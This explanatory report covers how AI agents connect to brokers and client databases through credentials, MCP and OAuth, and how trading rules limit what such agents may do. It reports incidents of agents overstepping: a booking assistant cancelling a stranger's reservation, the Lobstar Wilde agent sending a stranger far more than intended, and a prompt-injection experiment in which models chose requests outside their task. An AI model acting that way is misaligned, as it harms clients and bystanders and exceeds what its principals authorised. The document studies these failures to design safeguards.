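# Credentials and permitted actions: AI agents connected to trading platforms and client databases

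## AI agents, credentials and rules in trading and client systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling other systems. Investment firms have begun to connect agents to the systems that hold client records and execute trades, and some brokers let customers connect their own agents. An agent needs a credential, which is a password, API key, token or service account that a system accepts as proof that the caller may connect. The credential gives the agent access to the system, but what the client agreed to, what the firm allows and what the law requires determine whether the agent may sell a particular client's shares or read a particular client's file.

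*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision. An agent takes an instruction, fetches material from other resources, processes it, may take an action, and returns a response. The paper's project excludes, for now, outside agents from untrusted sources, so it is more relevant to an adviser's in-house agent than to one that a customer brings to a broker.

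In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA (the body that oversees US brokerage firms), Ruppert lists six types of AI agent that firms are beginning to explore. One is the trade execution agent, which analyses market conditions, generates trading strategies and executes transactions, with varying degrees of human oversight. One risk FINRA lists is that an agent may exceed the scope and authority that its user gave it or meant to give it.

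### From a sentence to an order

In an invented example, an adviser at a wealth-management firm uses an agent that can reach the firm's client database and 400 client accounts at a broker. The adviser types a one-sentence instruction to cut one client's holding in stock X to 5% of her account. Her account is worth $1,000,000 and holds 1,200 shares of X at $100 each, which is $120,000, or 12% of the total. Five per cent is $50,000, or 500 shares, so the right order sells 700 shares.

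The application that runs the agent receives the sentence and passes it to the language model with a list of tools, which are operations the model may request. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that specifies its arguments. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, lists tools including `get_accounts`, `get_equity_positions` (the shares a customer holds and what they cost), `review_equity_order` (which simulates an order and returns warnings) and `place_equity_order` (which sends the order). Robinhood warns customers that an agent can trade without their confirmation if they have asked it to act without their approval.

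The model outputs a tool call, which is one structured request from an agent to an outside system, such as a request to place an order or read a record. The model itself has no connection to the broker. *How tool use works*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose the broker in the example offers tools like Robinhood's. The model's first reply names the tool `get_equity_positions` and gives the client's account number. The application reads both from the reply, runs the code that queries the broker, and returns the result to the model. The result shows that the client holds 1,200 shares, and the model then calls `place_equity_order` with the account, the security, the side (sell) and the quantity (700). The application sends the order to the broker and reports the outcome to the model. The loop repeats until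 the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence in five steps, and the application also executes the code. Both companies' models therefore depend on ordinary software to carry out the actions they request. Anthropic does run some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but most tool calls go to tools that the customer's developers wrote, and a firm's order system would normally be one of these.

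The application attaches the credential to its request to the broker, and the model never needs to have it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 primary sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the user who asked for a task, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. In the example, these are the adviser, the model, the application and the broker. The client, who owns the shares, appears in the exchange only as an account number.

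### The Model Context Protocol

Developers can write separate code to connect an agent to each broker or database, or they can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives AI agents a common format for connecting to outside tools and data. An MCP server connects to the broker's system or the database and lists the tools it offers. An MCP client in the agent's application fetches that list and sends calls to the server.

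The standard has spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits with its release of 28 July 2026. One study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

The July announcement includes a complete sample call, containing a method (`tools/call`), the tool's name, its arguments, the protocol version, and the client software's name and version. It has no field for the purpose of the call or for anyone's approval. A developer who wants the server to have those facts has to add them to the call or keep them somewhere the server can look them up. This has mattered more since July because the new version removes sessions, and each request is now sent independently.

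The same release puts the tool's name in a message header, so that a gateway between agent and server can route or authorise calls without reading the message body. The gateway can identify an order from the header, but not its size unless the server's developers have marked the quantity to be copied into a header too, which the draft tools specification of the Model Context Protocol allows. That draft also requires servers to validate inputs and implement proper access controls, and it recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Whoever runs the server decides what counts as proper for a given client's account.

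### Kinds of credential

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, describes the credentials people give agents in early deployments. The table adds service accounts, which many firms use for all kinds of software.

| Credential | What it is | What follows when an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| User's password | The secret with which a person logs in | The system may be unable to tell the agent from the person |
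| Local user account | The agent runs on someone's computer under that person's login | The agent has the person's broad access and can impersonate the person |
| Static API key | A fixed string that a program sends with each request to a service's programming interface (API) | Anyone who has the key can use it, and it gives broad access to the service |
| Long-lived bearer token | A string that works for whoever presents it | It may carry some limits on use, but a thief can present it as easily as the owner |
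| OAuth access token | A token that an authorisation server issues under the OAuth standard, often for a short time | It can carry scopes and name the one service that should accept it |
| Service account | An account that an organisation creates for a program | The agent can reach everything the organisation opened to that account |

The categories overlap. An OAuth token is often also a bearer token, and a service account may connect with either a key or a token. A scope is a label on an access token that names a broad class of permitted operations, such as reading accounts or trading. It seldom specifies a single client or a number of shares.

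NIST is most critical of shared passwords and fixed keys. People leave keys in configuration files and logs where others can find them, and when an agent uses a person's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Suppose the firm in the example has done this. Its agent has its own service account, whose token has one scope for reading and one for trading, across all 400 accounts and the client database.

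### Authentication, authorisation and enforcement points

Authentication establishes who or what is calling, and authorisation determines whether the requested action may go ahead. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail in different ways. For example, a broker may know which agent sent an order without knowing whether that agent may place it for the client. Surapani and colleagues also note that an agent with a valid token can still lack authority for a specific request.

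The technical standards use "authorisation" more narrowly, which causes some confusion. OAuth, which Booth and colleagues describe as an authorisation standard, covers how a program obtains and presents a token. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, covers authentication. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, when an agent connects through MCP, an authorisation server issues the token. The MCP server then validates the token, checks that it names this server as its audience, and enforces the scopes and any local policy. A rule about one client's account would have to go into that local policy, since the earlier steps don't refer to individual clients.

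Under the draft authorisation text of the Model Context Protocol, developers may leave out token-based authorisation, and a server that communicates directly with the agent on the same machine should take its credentials from that machine's environment.

Policy-level authorisation is a decision about whether to allow one proposed action. Software or a person makes it by applying written rules to the action's details and circumstances. For the sale of 700 shares, the decision would depend on the account, the security, the quantity, the client's mandate and the status of her approval, whereas a token check covers only the token.

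Such a decision needs somewhere to take effect. An enforcement point is the place a tool call must pass through, where software allows, holds or refuses it. It can sit in several places:

- in the agent's own application, before the code runs. The 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol gave this application, which it terms the host, the task of enforcing consent requirements.
- in a gateway between the application and the outside system
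- in the MCP server
- in the broker's order system or the database itself

The choice affects what information is available. The application has the adviser's sentence, while the broker has the current position and every other order in the account, including those placed by people. The broker usually has no record of what the client told her adviser.

The words "must pass through" matter in that definition because an enforcement point in the MCP server cannot stop orders placed on the broker's website if the agent can also log in there with a password. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that removing a tool from the list the agent receives is insufficient if the agent can still call it. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a system of this kind in production. In their design, a proxy stands between the agent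 and the outside system and keeps the credential out of the agent's reach. The proxy can permit a call, deny it, or defer it until someone outside the agent decides.

A written instruction to the model, such as "never trade without approval", is not an enforcement point, though the model may well follow it. Millstone and colleagues object that the instruction relies on the same fallible model to interpret the task, read untrusted text and enforce its own limits. If the model ignores the instruction, its call still reaches the broker with a valid credential.

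### Governance context

Governance context means the facts and rules that determine whether an action is allowed: whose account it concerns, under what mandate, for what purpose, within which limits and with whose approval. A mandate is the client's or firm's record of what may be done in an account, by whom and within what limits.

The client's mandate in the example requires her approval for every trade and bars derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Sales above $50,000 in one security on one day also need a second sign-off at the firm. The right order sells $70,000 of X, so it needs both her approval and the second sign-off, even though the adviser has asked for it. Under the firm's own database rule, staff and software may read a client's records only for work on that client's account. Securities and privacy law add further duties.

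In a firm like this one, the mandate would probably be in the client agreement, her approval in an email or a note of a phone call, and the sign-off in a compliance system. An adviser who has looked after her account for years knows most of this without looking anything up. Ruppert observes that AI agents, unlike human employees, lack this kind of tacit knowledge. Millstone and colleagues illustrate the same gap with an agent whose job is to summarise the issues in one engineering project, but whose credential can read many projects. The system that stores the issues accepts a read of any of those projects, although the agent's job involves only one.

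The adviser's agent has a credential that would be valid for all five of the following calls. Some might still fail for other reasons, such as the broker's check of the account's holdings.

1. *Sell 700 shares of X from her account, with no approval.* The order is the right size, but it breaks the rule that she approves every trade.
2. *Sell 7,000 shares of X from her account.* The order exceeds the instruction tenfold, and she owns only 1,200 shares.
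3. *Sell 700 shares of X from another client's account.* The instruction covers one account, and the other client has approved nothing.
4. *Buy put options on X in her account.* A put option is a right to sell shares at a fixed price, and her mandate bars derivatives.
5. *Download every client's holdings.* The task concerns one client, and the firm's rule allows reads only for work on the account in question.

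The first call is the hardest to catch because its account, security, side and quantity are identical to those of the order the client might approve an hour later. Inspecting the message or the token would not distinguish the two.

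## What a credential proves and what it leaves out

The firm in the example could connect its agent using a password, an API key, an OAuth token or a database login. In their usual broad form, none of these stops any of the five calls. Narrower versions would stop some, but researchers disagree about how narrow they can be made.

### What each credential establishes

The table also includes the database role, a named set of permissions inside a database, such as permission to read the holdings table. These permissions apply to any program that logs in under that role.

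| Credential | What it establishes | Calls it stops in the example | Calls a narrower version could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's password | The caller knows the adviser's secret | None | 3 (wrong client's account) and 5 (every client's holdings), if the adviser's login excludes the other clients |
| API key | The caller holds the firm's key | None | 4 (put options), if the broker offers keys without options trading |
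| OAuth token with scopes | The caller has a current token for this service, with a read scope and a trade scope | None | 4, if the broker has a separate scope for options |
| Database role | The caller logged in under a role that can read the client tables | None | 5, if the database also filters rows by client |

The sale of 700 shares without approval (call 1) and the sale of 7,000 shares (call 2) are missing from the last column because a key or scope that blocked them would block all selling, including the correct order. The broker could issue a separate key for each account, but an agent that holds 400 keys can still use the wrong one.

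Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), a guide from a company that sells identity software, gives a similar example from customer support. An agent's job is to issue small goodwill refunds, but the only billing scope is `billing:write`. When a user asks it to refund a $10,000 order, the agent does so, because the scope covers refunds of any size. A developer could create a scope for refunds under $50, but Auth0 advises against it because the number of scopes would grow rapidly.

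The same limit applies to agents that connect through MCP, where the server's check is no more specific than the token's scopes unless the server's developers add their own rules.

### The parts of a request

Millstone and colleagues write the context of a tool call as (A, a, o, x, h), where A is the agent, a the action, o the resource, x the arguments and h the outside state that a trusted system can look up. The table applies this to the sale of 700 shares.

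| Part | In the example | Does an ordinary scope cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (A) | The firm's service account | No, but the token that carries the scope identifies it |
| Action (a) | Place an order | Yes, as a broad class such as trading |
| Resource (o) | The client's account | Seldom |
| Arguments (x) | Security X, sell, 700 shares | No |
| Outside state (h) | Her position, the price, other sales that day, her approval, the firm's second sign-off | No |

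The notation has no separate variable for the purpose of the call. If a system must account for why the agent is reading a file, it has to record the task as part of h.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same division in programming terms in *Beyond OAuth*. An operator is a tool such as "transfer", its operands are the arguments, and an operation is the two together. OAuth scopes cover operators, so if a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the right tool but changed the amount or the recipient, and all of them passed a check based on operators.

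The case against relying on credentials alone can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether an action is permitted depends on its arguments, the state of the account, earlier actions and the purpose.
2. The issuer usually creates the credential before these are known.
3. A credential can carry only what its issuer knew at the time.
4. A credential issued in the usual way therefore cannot settle whether a later action is permitted.

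The second step is the easiest to address. An authorisation server could wait until the agent has prepared its order, then issue a token that permits only that order. Several existing standards and prototypes partly support this approach.

### Tokens limited to a task's actions and resources

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of a moderately narrow token. The main experiment used five small language models and 128 hand-written tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. During each task, the model read material containing a planted instruction (a prompt injection) and then chose its next request. Hagverdiyev sent that request, unchanged, to the service under four arrangements. One used a valid token with no limit on actions or resources, and the other three limited the agent to the actions and resources its task needed.

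The models made 6,374 valid choices, of which 2,054 fell outside the task. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these, or between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's valid choices. With the narrower arrangements, it carried out none of them and refused no request that the task permitted. Because the choices were frozen, the difference came from the service's checks and not from a model choosing better on one run than another.

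The percentages come from small models on tasks built for the test, so they are a poor guide to how often a current commercial agent would go wrong. The result for narrow tokens also depends on listing the permitted actions and resources for each task in advance. Hagverdiyev did this by hand, but a firm would need a way to do it for every instruction an adviser types.

In the example, a token limited to selling X in the client's account would stop calls 3, 4 and 5. It would allow the sale of 7,000 shares, because the service in this design checks the action and the resource but not the quantity. It would also allow the sale the client has not approved.

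### Rich Authorization Requests

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), a 2023 extension to OAuth, can carry the quantity too. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, explain that a scope is enough for a request to read someone's profile but not for a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Under RAR, the application sends a structured object called `authorization_details`. Every object must have a `type`, and the designers of each API decide which other fields that type allows. A broker could define a type for share orders, and the request for the right order might then look like this:

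```json
[
  {
    "type": "share_order",
    "locations": ["https://broker.example/orders"],
    "actions": ["place"],
    "identifier": "account-0217",
    "security": "X",
    "side": "sell",
    "quantity": "700"
  }
]
```

The standard defines `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` as common fields. The type's name and the last three fields are inventions for this example.

The authorisation server must reject any type or field it does not recognise. If the object is valid, the server shows the details to the user, asks for consent and issues a token tied to what the user accepted. It must also make the details available to the broker's order system, which can then compare them with the incoming order. When a program requests a token under its own account, with no user present, the server checks its policy for that program instead. The firm's agent has a service account, so its tokens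 might never involve a consent screen.

A token with these details would stop calls 2 to 5, assuming the agent has no broader credential. It could also stop call 1 if the authorisation server asks the client herself for consent. Auth0 describes a similar arrangement in which a person sees the exact refund and the customer's name on a phone, and the server issues the token only after that person approves. If the request goes to the adviser instead, the token records the adviser's consent, but the mandate requires the client's.

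RAR therefore weakens the second step of the argument considerably. An issuer can have details of the account, security, side and quantity, and may have details of the approval, but some facts still change after it issues the token. Suppose the price of X falls from $100 to $80 before the agent sends the order. The client's other investments are still worth $880,000 and her 1,200 shares of X are now worth $96,000, so the account is worth $976,000. Five per cent of that is $48,800, or 610 shares. The right order now sells 590 shares, but the token still authorises the sale of 700.

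The broker would have to decide whether a token that permits the agent to sell 700 shares also permits it to sell fewer, such as 590. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two authorisation objects, because each API gives its fields their own meaning. The broker would also have to prevent repeat use, since nothing in the sample object limits it to one order. If the agent sent the order twice while the token was valid, the details would match both times.

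Developers can also grant too much by combining fields carelessly. In one example from the standard, an object lists read and write access in one field and contacts and photos in another. The token covers every combination, including writing to contacts. A developer who wants to read contacts and write only to photos has to send two objects.

RAR does not define metadata for describing its authorization details types, so developers rely on separate arrangements with each provider to learn which fields to send. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for software to discover those fields. Without something like it, an agent that can connect to many brokers would need custom code to request a narrow token from each one.

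Sharma and colleagues' deeper objection is that each call needs its own object with fixed values, so a task with several steps requires a series of approvals. They argue that users can't realistically verify them all and will switch on automatic approval. Some values also don't exist when the task begins. The adviser asked for a holding of 5%, and the agent can calculate the figure of 700 shares only after reading the position and the price.

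### Token exchange

Token exchange deals with a different part of the request, namely who is acting and for whom. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program exchanges one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token may work at only one downstream service and carry fewer scopes. In the RFC's sample exchange, it lasts one minute.

The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the agent impersonates the adviser, the broker receives a token that identifies only the adviser. With delegation, the token can name the adviser as the person represented and the agent as the actor. Naming both would address NIST's complaint that nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted. It would also let the broker refuse an order from an adviser who does not look after the client.

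The standard does not cover what the tokens contain or mean. The exchange also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so a firm that cancels the old token cannot assume that the new one stops working. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal for a standard, says that existing specifications lack a consistent way to show, across different kinds of token, that one party is acting for another. Even with a consistent format, the broker could know that an agent acts for the adviser without knowing what the adviser asked for.

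### PAuth and permission based on the task

Sharma and colleagues propose to give the receiving systems the instruction itself. In their design, called PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a user who submits a task thereby authorises the calls needed to carry it out, and no others. It works as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and a proxy sends it to the servers that the agent is connected to.
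2. A language model at each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The server never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program a formula for each call that the server should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this formula a slice.
4. When a server returns a value, such as a balance, it signs the value together with a record of where it came from. This signed package is an envelope.
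5. When the agent makes a call, the receiving server checks the signatures, evaluates the formula and compares the result with the arguments. If they differ, it asks the user.

In the main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi without asking the user to approve it separately, but it does ask about a payment of $301, or of $300 to anyone else.

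The adviser's instruction could produce a formula of the same kind:

shares to sell = shares held − (5% × account value ÷ price)

With the original figures, the formula gives 1,200 − (0.05 × $1,000,000 ÷ $100) = 700. At a price of $80 it gives 590, so it handles the price change better than a token with a fixed quantity. The broker would still need to supply current figures and stop them from changing between the check and the trade. Sharma and colleagues leave the second task to the server.

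Researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an argument, using the wrong tool or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted the calls needed for all 100 tasks and asked the user for approval before allowing any of the 634 others. The researchers had reworded the tasks where necessary to make them explicit. With the original wording, 71 tasks went through without a question, and PAuth asked for approval on the other 29 because they left details out or referred to information held elsewhere. An adviser's everyday instructions would probably be closer to the original wording.

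The perfect score also comes from a benchmark that PAuth's designers adapted, and they acknowledge that its tasks favour the method. PAuth depends on each server's language model translating the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than an unauthorised payment, because a wrong formula would rarely happen to match a wrong call. That seems reasonable for account numbers and exact amounts. It is less reassuring when the server's model and the agent misunderstand the task in the same way, for example if both read "cut to 5%" as "cut by 5%".

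PAuth can also expose private information, because servers receive the text of the task. An instruction that mentions a client's divorce as the reason for a sale would go to the broker along with the order.

Call 1 shows a more basic limit of PAuth. The adviser asked for the sale of 700 shares, so the order matches the task and PAuth would accept it, although the client has approved nothing. PAuth establishes that the agent is following its user's instruction, but the user may have no right to give that instruction. Sharma and colleagues treat this as a separate question of access control, to be settled by standing rules that an administrator writes. They point out that neither check replaces the other. A limit of $500 per payment does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

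### Whether the backend honours the token

These methods work only if the receiving system checks the details. With RAR, a broker could accept a token that specifies 700 shares but check only whether it permits trading. PAuth has no effect on a server whose operator has not installed it. For such servers, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that would hold the ordinary OAuth tokens, check each call and forward only those that pass.

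Millstone and colleagues make a similar point about RAR and token exchange. Both help when the authorisation service has the details of the assignment and every backend can enforce the resulting limits, but the credential an agent receives may cover far more than the assignment. The firm would also have to take away the agent's old trading token, because the narrow token restricts nothing if the application can still use the old one.

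### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The agent's service account has what security researchers call ambient authority. The account's permissions apply to any request the agent sends, and the agent doesn't have to specify which permission it is using or on whose behalf it is acting. Ordinary programs work this way too. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machines that host them.

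Norman Hardy described the resulting problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to record usage statistics in a system directory, which also held the operator's billing file. A user who could not write to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly, but the request had come from someone who lacked that permission.

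An agent can be a deputy of this kind. Suppose an assistant at the firm may read client records but not trade. The assistant asks the agent to sell 700 shares, the agent sends the order under its own service account, and the broker accepts it. The agent can also misuse its authority by following instructions in a document it reads. Sharma and colleagues trace the problem to attaching authority to the intermediary instead of to each operation.

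Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler both the file's name and permission to write to it, so that the compiler would not use its own permissions. Some recent systems apply this idea to agents by issuing a capability token for each call.

Not every failure in the example is a confused deputy problem. If the adviser asks for the right sale and the agent orders 7,000 shares by mistake, nobody else has exploited the agent's authority, but the broker still receives the order under a valid credential.

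### A missing permission check

Some failures that people blame on agents happen because a backend omits an ordinary check. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity outlet, recounts a 2026 case in which a Melbourne man booked gym classes through an assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant found that the gym's booking system did not check whether a member was cancelling someone else's reservation. The assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, moving him from fourth to third, and could not undo the cancellation. The commentary retells the story without quoting the gym or the member, so the details need some caution.

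The gym's system could have prevented this by checking whether the logged-in member owned the reservation, using information that any booking system should have. The check would not have required any information about the man's instruction to his assistant. A person with some technical skill could have used the same gap without an agent, although an agent may find it sooner.

By contrast, when the broker in the example receives call 3, the sale from the wrong client's account, it checks the firm's service account and finds that it has permission to trade there. To refuse the order, the broker would need to know that the adviser's task concerned another client. The broker's permission checks are working, so the firm can't solve this by asking the broker to repair them.

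After an incident, the backend's developers should add a check if the backend already had the facts it needed to refuse. Otherwise, someone has to supply the missing facts or put a check where they are available. The sale of 7,000 shares could be either case. A broker can see that the client owns only 1,200, but some accounts let customers sell shares they don't own, and in those accounts the order's size alone would not show that anything was wrong.

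The SC Media column gives a brokerage equivalent of the gym's gap: an order limit that appears in the user interface but the server does not enforce. An agent that calls the server directly would never encounter that limit.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent with a valid key gave away far more than intended. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reports that the developer Nik Pash gave the agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency, on 20 February. Pash told the agent to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

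A user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent all its Lobstar tokens. Finder, a financial comparison site, dates the transfer to 22 February and reports that the agent had meant to send a small tip. The agent valued the tokens at about a quarter of a million dollars. The recipient reportedly sold them for around $40,000, so the agent's figure overstates what a quick sale could have raised.

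Pash later published an explanation, which SolanaFloor summarises. An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving the agent's working memory. After Pash restarted the agent, it still had its identity files and long-term notes, but it had lost track of its wallet balance and of where its 52 million tokens had come from.

Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, reports that Pash's account ruled out a deliberate prompt injection. The company also allows that the episode may have been a marketing stunt. The explanation of the agent's state comes from its developer, and the agent's own posts are weak evidence of why it acted, so the reason for the transfer is much less well established than the transfer itself.

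The key worked as intended, because a valid signature shows only that the holder of the wallet's key authorised the transfer. The agent had decided to give money to a stranger, which its developer had left it free to do, but it sent the wrong amount. The wallet's balance would have exposed the error, but the agent had lost track of it along with other outside state. No broker stood between the agent and the network, and Edge & Node notes that the agent had no hard limit on transaction size. A cap of $1,000 per transfer, enforced by software that the agent could not change or bypass, would have stopped the payment without any information about the agent's purpose.

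## The rules that decide whether a trade or a use of client data is permitted

Lobstar Wilde's developer had set almost no limits on it, but an adviser at a brokerage firm works under many. These come from the law, FINRA, the firm and the client. Employees learn them from training, a compliance manual and colleagues.

The same rules apply whether a person or an AI agent places the order. FINRA (2025) states in its 2026 annual oversight report that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral, and that they and the securities laws continue to apply when firms use generative AI. A firm could hardly excuse a trade the client never authorised by saying that software placed it.

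### Discretion over an account

Discretion is the power to decide on a trade without asking the client first. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a firm or its representative may exercise it only if the client has already authorised one or more named individuals in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. A designated person at the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the accounts often enough to catch trading that is excessive in size or frequency for the account. The rule binds FINRA's member firms and their staff. Investment advisers outside FINRA work under other law, so the example assumes that the firm is a member.

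The client in the example has granted no discretion, because her mandate requires her approval for every trade. If she orders the sale of a definite amount of a specified security, the rule still lets the adviser choose the time and price without written authority. This permission expires at the end of the business day on which she gives it, unless she extends it in a signed and dated instruction. The firm must record any use of it on the order ticket. Instructions for institutional accounts can last longer.

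Suppose a client phones on Monday morning and orders the sale of 700 shares of X. The agent could watch the market and sell at three that afternoon. If it waits until Tuesday, the authority has lapsed, even though the account, security, quantity and credential are unchanged.

Now suppose she says only that she wants X cut to 5% of her account. She has named the security but not the number of shares to sell, which would be 700 at a price of $100 and 590 at $80. It is hard to call that a definite amount, because whoever chooses when to apply the formula also chooses the quantity. Someone could still argue that the formula leaves nothing to choose, but a cautious firm would ask her to approve a specific number of shares.

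The requirement to name individuals also causes difficulty in accounts where the client has granted discretion, because a client who names her adviser has not named an AI agent. The adviser still exercises discretion if he or she decides what to sell and the agent only carries out the sale. It is much less clear that the adviser made the decision if the agent chooses which holding to sell and the adviser never reviews the choice. Rule 3260 has no provision on software, and its latest amendment took effect in May 2019, well before firms had agents of this kind.

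### The client's best interest and her restrictions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, imposes a broader duty through Regulation Best Interest. When a brokerage firm recommends a trade to a retail customer, it must act in that customer's best interest, without putting its own interest first. The firm must weigh the risks, rewards and costs against what it knows about the customer. It must also consider whether a series of recommended trades is excessive, even if each trade would be reasonable alone.

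Suppose the adviser recommended selling X, and the client bought her shares years ago at $20 each. Selling 700 of them at $100 would realise a gain of $56,000, and at a tax rate of 15% she would owe $8,400. The tax may be worth paying to reduce her risk, but it may be a waste if she plans to give the shares to a charity in December. An agent can look up what she paid through a tool like Robinhood's `get_equity_positions`, but the adviser may not have written down her plans for December.

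Restrictions in the mandate are usually easier to enforce. Software can enforce her ban on derivatives by checking the type of security. A percentage cap takes more work, because a holding can exceed it without anyone trading. If her mandate capped each security at 15% of the account, her 1,200 shares of X would be within the cap at $100 a share, when they make up 12%. At $130 they would be worth $156,000 in an account worth $1,036,000, or 15.1%. Whether the firm must then sell, or must only avoid buying more, depends on the cap's wording.

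### Restricted lists, barriers and separation of duties

A restricted list names securities in which the firm forbids or limits trading, often because it is advising the issuer on a merger or holds confidential information about the issuer. Many firms also keep a watch list that only compliance staff see. The staff monitor trading in those securities without blocking it, since a refusal would tip off the adviser. Software can quickly check an order against either list, but if it tells the agent why an order was refused, the agent may pass the reason on to the adviser or the client.

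Information barriers keep confidential information in one part of a firm, such as the merger team, away from the people who trade or advise clients. The Securities Exchange Act requires brokerage firms to keep written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information. An agent with access to both sides can defeat a barrier without exceeding its permissions on any system, because what it reads in the merger team's files may affect which trades it proposes. FINRA lists effective barriers among the practices it has observed at firms that trade exchange-traded products.

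Separation of duties means the person who asks for a transaction cannot also approve it. FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to have procedures that stop supervisors from supervising their own activities, with limited exceptions. In the example, someone other than the adviser should give the second sign-off on the $70,000 sale. If the agent could also log in to the compliance system under a colleague's name, the record would show that two people had agreed when only one had made a decision.

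### Credit limits, position limits and client data

Credit limits cap what a customer can buy with borrowed money, and position limits cap the size of a holding. Both depend on what else is in the account. Limits on exchange-traded options can also depend on other accounts, because the rules combine positions that one person controls or that several people build up in concert. An agent trading options in 400 accounts could stay within the limit in each account but exceed it when the positions are combined.

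The SEC's Regulation S-P requires brokerage firms to have written policies for protecting customer information. In 2024 the SEC amended it to also require a programme for detecting, responding to and recovering from unauthorised access to that information or unauthorised use of it. According to FINRA, larger firms had to comply by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026, so all firms now have to comply. The coverage of unauthorised use matters for agents because an agent with a valid login can still use what it reads for something that nobody authorised. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further and bars firms from using personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it.

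### What each rule requires someone to know

The table lists the facts needed to apply each rule and when they become available. The last column shows whether software can check the rule exactly on a single action, only over a series of actions, or only with judgement.

| Rule | Facts needed | When they become known | How far software can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written discretion | Whom the client authorised, and whether the firm accepted the account | Before the task | Exactly |
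| Time-and-price exception | The security and quantity the client ordered, and the day she ordered them | When she gives the order | Exactly |
| Excessive trading | All recent trades, the client's resources and the character of the account | Over weeks or months | Only with judgement, over a series |
| Best interest | The client's circumstances, the costs, the alternatives and the firm's conflicts | When someone makes the recommendation | Only with judgement |
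| Ban on derivatives | The mandate and the type of security | The mandate before the task, the security when the agent prepares the order | Exactly |
| Cap on one holding | The mandate, current holdings, open orders and prices | When the order arrives | Only over a series |
| Restricted list | The security, the account and the current list | When the order arrives, since the list can change at any time | Exactly |
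| Information barrier | What the agent has read, where it came from and who will see the result | As the agent works | Access exactly, influence only with judgement |
| Separation of duties | Who made the request and who approved it | When the second person approves | Exactly, if each has a separate login |
| Second sign-off above $50,000 a day | All sales of that security in the account that day | At each order | Only over a series |
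| Credit and position limits | Cash, positions, open orders and prices, sometimes across accounts | When the order arrives | Only over a series |
| Purpose limits on data | The task, and the purpose for which the firm holds the record | When the task begins, or later if it changes | Only with judgement, unless the firm records the task and the data it needs |

An entry of "exactly" applies only if the firm has the facts in a form software can read. If the client's approval exists only in a note of a phone call, someone must first record it in that form. The rules that depend on a series also need a reliable running total. Two sales of $35,000 would each be under the firm's daily threshold but together would exceed it.

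The written authorisation and the mandate are the only facts in the table that an issuer could be sure of having when it creates a long-lived credential. Some of the judgement rules need a person to apply them even if every fact is on file. For example, a program can calculate how often an account turns over, but someone who knows the client has to decide whether that is too often for her.

### The SEC's market access rule

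Securities regulators dealt with a version of this problem before language models existed. In the 2000s some US brokers let trading firms send orders to exchanges under the broker's own market participant identifier, the code exchanges use to identify which member an order comes from. With unfiltered sponsored access, which traders called naked access, the orders went to the market without passing through the broker's systems or being checked by the broker. The orders carried a valid identifier, and the exchange accepted them. The SEC adopted a rule against the practice in November 2010, citing a press estimate that such orders made up 38% of average daily trading volume in US shares.

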